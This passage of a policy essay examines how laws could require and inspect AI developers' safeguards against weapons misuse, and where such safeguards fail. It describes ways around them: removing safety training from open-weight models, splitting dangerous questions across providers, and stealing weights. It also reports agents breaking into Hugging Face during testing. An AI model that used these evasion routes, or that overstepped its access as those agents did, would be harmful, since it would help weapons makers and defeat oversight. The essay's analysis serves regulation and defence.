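Under the safety-case clause, the inspector examines the developer's argument, checking whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether the red team resembled the attackers it stood in for, and which routes into the system nobody tested. Of the sample clauses, only this one would make a developer account for a forged application to a trusted-access programme as well as a clever prompt.

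The wording would remain usable as testing improves, because developers could submit new kinds of evidence. Each accepted case would still need an expiry date, since a newly published jailbreak can quickly invalidate it.

A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and had treated the document as a formality. AI developers could easily make a similar mistake by taking the absence of an attack as evidence that their safeguards work. A regulator with few specialists would struggle to challenge them, because the developer knows the system better and can choose which uncertainties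 to emphasise.

A sensible law would probably combine these forms. It could name the functions that every covered service needs, let an agency set and update a minimum test result, and require a safety case only for models that could give serious help with weapons if they had no safeguards. Inspectors could check the functions every week, the tests would expose components that are documented but don't work, and the few specialists could concentrate on the most dangerous systems.

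### What current rules require

Current rules mostly leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. They differ more in what outsiders may see.

| Rule | Who chooses the safeguards | What outsiders may see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, in a plan that follows the Code of Practice or achieves the same by other means | The European Commission can demand documents and test models; the public may get a summary |
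| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer, in a published framework | The public sees the framework, with redactions; the state also gets reports of serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, in a published framework | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, in a similar framework | Auditors also examine compliance from 2028 |
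| White House accord of September 2026 | The company, through its own internal controls | An external auditor |

The European rules give officials the strongest powers. The Commission has been able to enforce them against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, have experts evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, mentions refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and access for vetted users, but only as examples of suitable measures.

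GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argued in October 2026 that the requirements leave developers too much discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Officials can't easily compare results because the methods and baselines differ. Evaluations have focused on the standard public service and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. Officials also see little of what companies do when a new risk is discovered.

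Two of GovAI's five priorities would bring the European system closer to the stricter ways of drafting the duty. Developers would link each capability level to named responses and report how well their safeguards perform and withstand attack. The EU's AI Office would have to issue new guidance or revise the Code to implement some of the recommendations.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach. It argues that lawmakers risk locking in measures that don't work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and publish the evidence, while the government checks their claims. This is a good reason to start with companies' own plans, which generate the evidence that a stricter rule would need.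 It is a weaker reason to rely on those plans permanently, because a vague plan is hard to violate.

Writing such a plan need not take much effort. METR (2025) published a free example framework, based mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53, with placeholders for companies to fill in. METR warned that it did not believe its framework "reduces risks to acceptable levels", and that the example might not fully comply with the rules. This illustrates that a document can resemble what the law requires while the system it covers is far from safe.

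Companies can also change their plans. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures in time. Under SB 53, a company may weaken its framework in a similar way if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An inspector would then have to judge the company by the looser text. Sofi also notes that no Californian, New York or European rule specifically covers evaluations of a model's ability to help with weapons.

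The White House accord commits companies to internal controls, outside audits and board supervision, with attention to biosecurity. *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that the accord has no effective means of enforcement. A company could skip its audit without breaking any law, as President Trump himself in effect conceded when he called the accord "morally binding".

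A separate federal programme tests models before release, and outsiders can learn even less about it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies may voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. The criteria are confidential, and nobody has to publish the results or name the companies that took part. Some secrecy makes sense for the test questions, but a safeguard duty could still publish the pass mark. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export-control rules for encryption have long published the threshold, such as key length, while keeping the government's assessment methods classified.

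### Hazard levels

The US proposal closest to a full safeguard duty appeared in November 2026. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document, would have federal agencies and national laboratories sort models into hazard levels and set the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to facilities and models. The proposal limits the examiners to national security and excludes content moderation and business decisions.

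The precedents for this are the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Biosafety levels work well because a laboratory usually knows which organism it has and how it affects people. An AI model's hazard level would have to come from evaluations, which can be inconclusive, as Anthropic's were on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons. If the higher level required expensive safeguards, a developer would have a strong reason to resolve that uncertainty in its own favour. The agencies could instead assign the higher level until the evidence ruled it out, though this would restrict some models that were safe.

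A level would also have to specify safeguards for each deployment configuration. A rule based only on the model would apply the same restrictions to vetted researchers and the public, so they would be either too strict for the researchers or too loose for the public.

A law can also define the systems it covers too narrowly. Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

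### Choosing and paying the inspectors

Supporters of a federal law disagree about who should inspect. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants government examiners to check every developer against binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). It would let accredited private firms help only once their market was strong enough to resist capture by the developers.

In a scenario by ARI, examiners based at an imaginary developer have known about a new model for months. Forty-five days before the company plans to use the model internally, a team of specialists in one kind of risk arrives from a national laboratory. The team tests for that risk at every covered developer. Dividing the work this way makes sense because the resident examiners would know where the company keeps its exemptions, while the visitors could tell whether its classifiers were worse than a competitor's.

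Anthropic has proposed a lighter arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies periodically. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only a federal judge could then suspend the model.

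That threshold suits emergencies better than inspections. An evaluator who found that a classifier had been off for a month might see no sign of an imminent attack, so the failure would probably not meet the test for suspension. A safeguard duty needs smaller penalties that apply earlier, such as daily fines for missing a repair deadline.

The draft would let companies pay their evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still hope to be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In the experiment, some plants were randomly assigned auditors who received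 a fixed fee from a central pool and whose work was checked with repeat measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less. Measuring pollution is simpler than testing a classifier, but the incentives are much the same, so a regulator should assign the evaluators even if the companies provide the money.

Voluntary access can also turn out narrower than promised. In November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot programme for outside evaluators appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had offered. A law could settle how much access inspectors get by listing the records, systems and staff they may consult.

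### What may change in 2027

In September 2026, ARI and other groups, including FAR.AI, asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework with both elements in October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards, and auditors would verify before release that a developer met the federal safeguards. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Cantwell could return as chair of the committee that handles the subject.

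The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on oversight of advanced AI, would originally have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. A week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that the text of the new bill had not yet appeared.

California may move sooner. On 18 November the state published recommendations for safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). They include independent monitors at the companies and emergency shutdown orders, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on them from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). If the legislature agrees, California,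 which pioneered the use of plans written by developers themselves, would be among the first to replace them with government standards.

### Inspection between states

A national law binds only developers within its jurisdiction, and other governments may doubt that it is enforced. An international duty could require each state to regulate its own developers and let other states review how well it does so.

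UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is a rough precedent for a safeguard duty. Since 2004 it has required every state to adopt and enforce effective laws against non-state actors acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials, equipment and technology. The resolution does not mention AI, but a government could reasonably present a safeguard duty as one of these controls.

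States report their measures to a committee of the Security Council, whose experts record the relevant laws in a table called a matrix. The committee uses the matrix to organise assistance and discussion. It does not grade compliance or investigate alleged violations, and it visits a state only by invitation. It could therefore record that a country had passed a safeguard law, but could not establish whether any classifier was running. The FATF's reviews of banking rules would be a better precedent, because its assessors visit countries and rate the results as well as the laws.

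The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspectors and technical expertise. Under its treaty, its 193 member states must never help anyone, "in any way", to do what the treaty forbids, and must impose the same prohibitions on people and companies in their territory. In March 2026 the OPCW published a report on AI and chemical weapons, and it wants AI companies to work with it. But Sofi explains that the OPCW cannot make a private company submit its evaluations, disclose its red-team results or consult inspectors before a release. Member states would have to create those duties in national law or agree to give the OPCW new powers.

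Biology has no equivalent body. The Biological Weapons Convention still lacks a standing verification system, partly because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and partly because governments disagreed about commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. Daley discusses these obstacles in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements.

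His main example is the negotiation in early 1963 over how many on-site inspections a year would verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each government had to decide how much doubt it would accept and how much spying it would risk to reduce that doubt. No seismologist had calculated either figure. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

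Negotiators of AI safeguards would face the same kind of choice. Suppose each visit to a developer had an independent 30% chance of revealing that a classifier was off for some customers. Three visits a year would find the gap about 66% of the time, and seven would find it about 92% of the time. Engineers could refine the 30% estimate, but governments would have to decide whether to accept the remaining 8% chance of missing the gap.

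More access would also reveal more secrets. Daley mainly discusses limits on computing power, where a rival could learn from usage records how fast a country can develop new models. For safeguards, the most sensitive record might be the list of trusted-access customers, because it could identify a country's weapons laboratories and biodefence researchers. Daley recommends that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected and kept. For instance, an inspector might learn how many customers had exemptions and examine a few randomly chosen files without seeing the other names.

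States can already check some safeguards without anyone's permission. A government laboratory can buy accounts for a foreign company's public chatbot and send it the same dangerous questions every month, much as seismologists monitor for explosions abroad. It cannot do this with a model that only a foreign ministry or a few vetted laboratories may use. Governments could therefore follow the 1963 precedent and agree first on safeguards for public services, though this would leave out the versions with the fewest restrictions.

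## What would stay unverified under full compliance

Even if every country with a leading AI company adopted a safeguard duty and every covered developer passed every inspection, people could still get help with weapons from AI systems. Chatbots might refuse dangerous requests, classifiers might run on all the traffic they should, and red teams might work for months without getting through, but the duty works only for services that a developer declares and controls.

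| Route | What the duty covers | Possible further check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | The model on the day of release | Tampering tests before release | Some useful models would stay closed |
| Stolen weights | Nothing after the theft | Inspection of the developer's security | Slower work for staff |
| Unsafeguarded versions for staff and testers | Little, because their users need the safeguards off | A register of versions and users, with logs | Slower research |
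| Government and military systems | Whatever the government chooses to include | Foreign inspectors, or inspection of weapons facilities | Military secrets |
| Biological design tools | Very little | Control of data and access, screening of DNA orders | Obstacles for ordinary biologists |
| Requests split across providers | Each provider's own part | Comparison of suspicious accounts | Privacy |
| Small or undeclared systems | Nothing | Thresholds based on tested ability | Tests of many small developers |

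### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse, publish a classifier with it, and pass an inspection. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the classifier and train the refusals away. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the developer can't take the model back. When outsiders found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for its open-weight GPT-oss-120B, which had more than three million downloads a month.

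The danger depends on how capable these models are. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag on cyber tasks at 4–7 months in July, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the leading open-weight model was 6–7 months behind on Epoch's cyber index. None of these figures measures help with biological or chemical weapons.

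Researchers are trying to make safeguards tamper-resistant, meaning harder to remove. Most methods add training after the model has acquired its skills, and they have worked poorly. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing these methods, notes that papers often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one update of the model's parameters. Independent red teams put the real limit at several hundred. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) surveys fifteen defences and explains why they erode when an attacker keeps training.

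Removing dangerous material before training works better. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained on text with dual-use biology filtered out, kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing if the attacker already had suitable texts. Filtering also seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics, so a well-filtered model would be little use to a vaccine researcher.

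A regulator could require a red team to attack each model before its developer publishes the weights, with a budget of, say, $10,000 for retraining. On present evidence, almost any model with dangerous abilities would fail, so the test would in effect ban releasing their weights. Such a ban would have drawbacks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers in July not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disputed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and thought the opposite at least as likely.

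The test would have to take place before the weights are released, which is feasible. The Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test by the British and American institutes, appeared on 23 July, although neither institute could have stopped the release. Governments do not always publish so quickly. According to a former State Department official's account in Just Security, the US institute tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unused for months. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly did not cover open models when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

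### Stolen weights and unsafeguarded versions

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do everything that the user of an open-weight model can. The company's service would look the same after the theft, so its safeguards would still pass every inspection.

To cover theft of a model's weights, inspectors would have to examine the company's security. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in under three hours over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second. If the machines that hold the weights could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the copy would take 100 days, and anyone checking outgoing traffic weekly would have many chances to notice it. An inspector could test the limit by trying to send out a harmless file of the same size. The company would need exceptions whenever it moved the model to another data centre, and its engineers would have to work through restricted tools.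 The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Developers also keep unsafeguarded versions themselves, for good reasons. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared that Chinese open-weight model with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. A law that prohibited such versions would make it harder to find out which models need strong safeguards. But if the law exempted them, a developer's full compliance wouldn't show who uses the unsafeguarded versions.

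A register could list every unsafeguarded version, its users, its purpose and the date when access ends. The risk depends heavily on the number of users. If 500 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse is about 5% a year, compared with about 0.5% for 50 people. An inspector could count the users and read a sample of their logs, which the developer would have to keep. Researchers would face delays while waiting for approval, and the list of names would be valuable to a foreign spy.

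### When the state is the user

According to the policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), withholding information and materials may block a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Misuse safeguards withhold information, and a government can get around them by ordering a company in its territory to supply an unfiltered model, retraining an open-weight model, or building its own.

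National inspectors would find it hard to object, because they would have to report their own defence ministry. Because the researchers who planned to alter the chikungunya virus at a military institute were using Anthropic's service, the company could ban them. If they had used a model on the institute's own computers, the company would not have known about the plan.

Other states could ask to inspect military data centres. Their inspectors would have to distinguish weapons research from biodefence, in which scientists ask many of the same questions. The inspectors would also see unrelated secrets. Governments that argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban seem unlikely to accept data centre inspections soon. A government could more easily declare how many of its systems run without safeguards and who authorised them. Nobody could confirm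 the number, although a whistleblower could reveal that it was false.

Looking for the weapon may be more practical than looking for the AI system that helped design it. OPCW inspectors already look for chemical weapons, but biological weapons have no equivalent inspectorate, and a safeguard duty for AI companies would not fill that gap.

### Biological design tools

A biological design tool works with molecular data instead of conversation. A scientist might enter a protein's sequence and receive a prediction of how a mutation would change the protein. The input doesn't include a purpose, so the tool has very little basis for refusing.

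BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the latest edition of that report, says that only 3% of 375 such tools surveyed have any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% have a high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best-performing tools therefore has a high potential for misuse and is free to copy.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested whether filtering could help. They trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, leaving viral proteins out of the data for some of them, and compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between the two by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for other proteins.

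The loss varied widely by virus family, and most of it came from retroviruses, which include HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the loss was only 0.018, so an inspector who saw only the average could badly overestimate the protection. Maiwald and colleagues also showed that retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80. They measured how well the models predict, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

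The paper concludes that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. The experiment gives some support for controlling data, since models trained without certain virus families learned little about them from the others. Controlling data could work for a newly discovered virus, but the sequences of most known viruses are already public. Virologists would also have to apply, perhaps during an outbreak, for data they now download freely.

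Companies that make DNA can screen orders as a later check. This check applies whichever AI system, if any, produced the design. But screening against a list of known dangerous sequences may miss a design that resembles none of them.

### Split requests and small systems

Suppose a weapons project requires asking 60 questions, each harmless by itself, and companies review any account that asks 20 related questions. Someone who divides the questions equally among six companies asks each only ten, which triggers no review even though all six comply with the duty. Boko Haram's units have already used several companies' models, although for conventional weapons. Stricter filters would not help much, because people also ask these questions for ordinary reasons.

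Companies could compare scrambled versions of their suspicious users' identity numbers and reveal only the matches. But this would link many innocent scientists' research interests across companies and would work only for users who had shown identification. It would also miss anything done on a private computer, so an attacker could take the difficult but innocent questions to a strong closed model and the openly dangerous ones to a weaker open-weight model without safeguards.

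Small models are exempt from the duty if the law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year or less. If that pattern continues, a model with abilities like those that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5 in June 2026 could run on a home computer by mid-2027. Power meters and network taps might one day expose a hidden data centre, but they would be useless for finding a single machine.

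A law could base its threshold on tested ability instead. An agency that tested 200 smaller models a year at $50,000 each would spend $10 million, which a rich country could easily afford. But the developers, many of them university groups without a compliance department, would face delays, and undeclared models would still go untested.

### If permissive models are free anyway

SecureBio objects that strict safeguards on closed models protect little while permissive open models are free to download. This objection concerns the safeguards and models of 2026, and other tests support its premise. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Even a perfect classifier on a closed model would not stop an attacker who can get equally good help from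 a downloaded one.

The best reply is that open models often give worse help than closed ones. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the leading American models exploited flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to gain the most serious kind of control over the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 did so in none. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, so it failed for lack of ability. An attacker who needs the strongest models therefore still has to get past the safeguards on closed ones. This reply fails for any weapon that an older model can help make, and the gap in cyber ability may not exist in biology. Even in the cyber tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of its ten attempts.

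Safeguards also give defenders time to prepare before the same ability becomes freely available. In the earlier invented example, safeguards reduced the risk from 0.25 to 0.05 successful attacks a year, so a four-month delay would prevent about 0.07 attacks and a one-year delay would prevent 0.2. The AI Security Institute considers the lag a chance for cyber defenders to prepare, and a software company can do a lot in four months. New vaccines and stockpiles usually take much longer. As preparation time, the delay may therefore be worth least for biological weapons, and it is worth nothing if nobody uses it.

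Chatbot refusals will probably deter some would-be attackers who are beginners, but avoiding a refusal now takes little skill. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that journalists used free software to remove the safeguards from one of Meta's models in under ten minutes, without special hardware. The software's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Most of those users presumably had no interest in weapons. The strongest open-weight models are also too large for a home computer, so deterrence may last longer for beginners than for a group with its own servers, perhaps up to a year if Epoch AI's estimate for consumer hardware holds. It will end sooner if someone offers a strong altered model as an online service.

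SecureBio's objection is therefore a good reason to add a rule for open-weight releases. It is a weaker reason to drop safeguards on closed models, since dropping them would give attackers the strongest models immediately. But without a rule for open weights, requiring safeguards on closed models would help less whenever the lag between closed and open-weight models shrank, even if every closed model passed every test.

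### What a pass or a breach proves

Someone could still get uplift from a model that passes. In the same invented example, the safeguarded model still added 0.04 successful attacks a year to the number that would happen without AI. Over ten years of perfect compliance, the chance of at least one additional attack would be about one in three.

A breach of the safeguards also doesn't show that the model helped anyone carry out an attack. With the same figures, turning off all the safeguards for a month would add at most about 0.017 attacks, so at most about one such breach in 60 would lead to an attack. A breach might not lead to one because nobody asked a dangerous question that month, or because the answers were wrong or useless to a beginner.

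A law should therefore penalise the missing safeguard, without requiring proof that anyone was helped. Governments would also have to be careful about what they infer from an inspection, because a clean report on a country's AI companies is no evidence about its weapons laboratories, and a faulty classifier is very weak evidence of a weapons programme.

### Replacing the ban or keeping both

One could conclude that the safeguard duty should replace the outcome ban. A developer that had done everything the duty required would still break an absolute ban whenever one attacker got past its safeguards. Its safest response would be to refuse nearly all biology questions, which would hinder medical research. A ban that can't be verified also encourages states to accuse each other of violations, with no way to settle the dispute. Politicians might also point to the ban as proof that they had dealt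 with the problem.

Some of the worst conduct would violate only the ban. Rules about public chatbots may not cover a minister who orders an unfiltered model for a weapons programme, an employee who sells access to an internal version, or a company that publishes a model's weights even though its own tests show the model could help start a pandemic. If a whistleblower or a leaked document later reveals such a case, prosecutors need a law that forbids it.

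The Chemical Weapons Convention bans helping anyone develop or use chemical weapons, and it also requires inspections of declared sites. Inspectors can't confirm that nobody has given such help, but few people would consider that a reason to remove the ban.

Keeping both the ban and the duty seems better, provided that the ban applies to people who knowingly give substantial help with such weapons. A developer that met the duty but was deceived by a clever attacker would then not be guilty of a crime, while one that concealed a jailbreak it knew weapons makers were using could be, even if it had passed every inspection. Proving what a developer knew is hard, and the ban would tempt companies to learn as little as possible about their users. The duty would limit that temptation by requiring them to monitor accounts and keep records.
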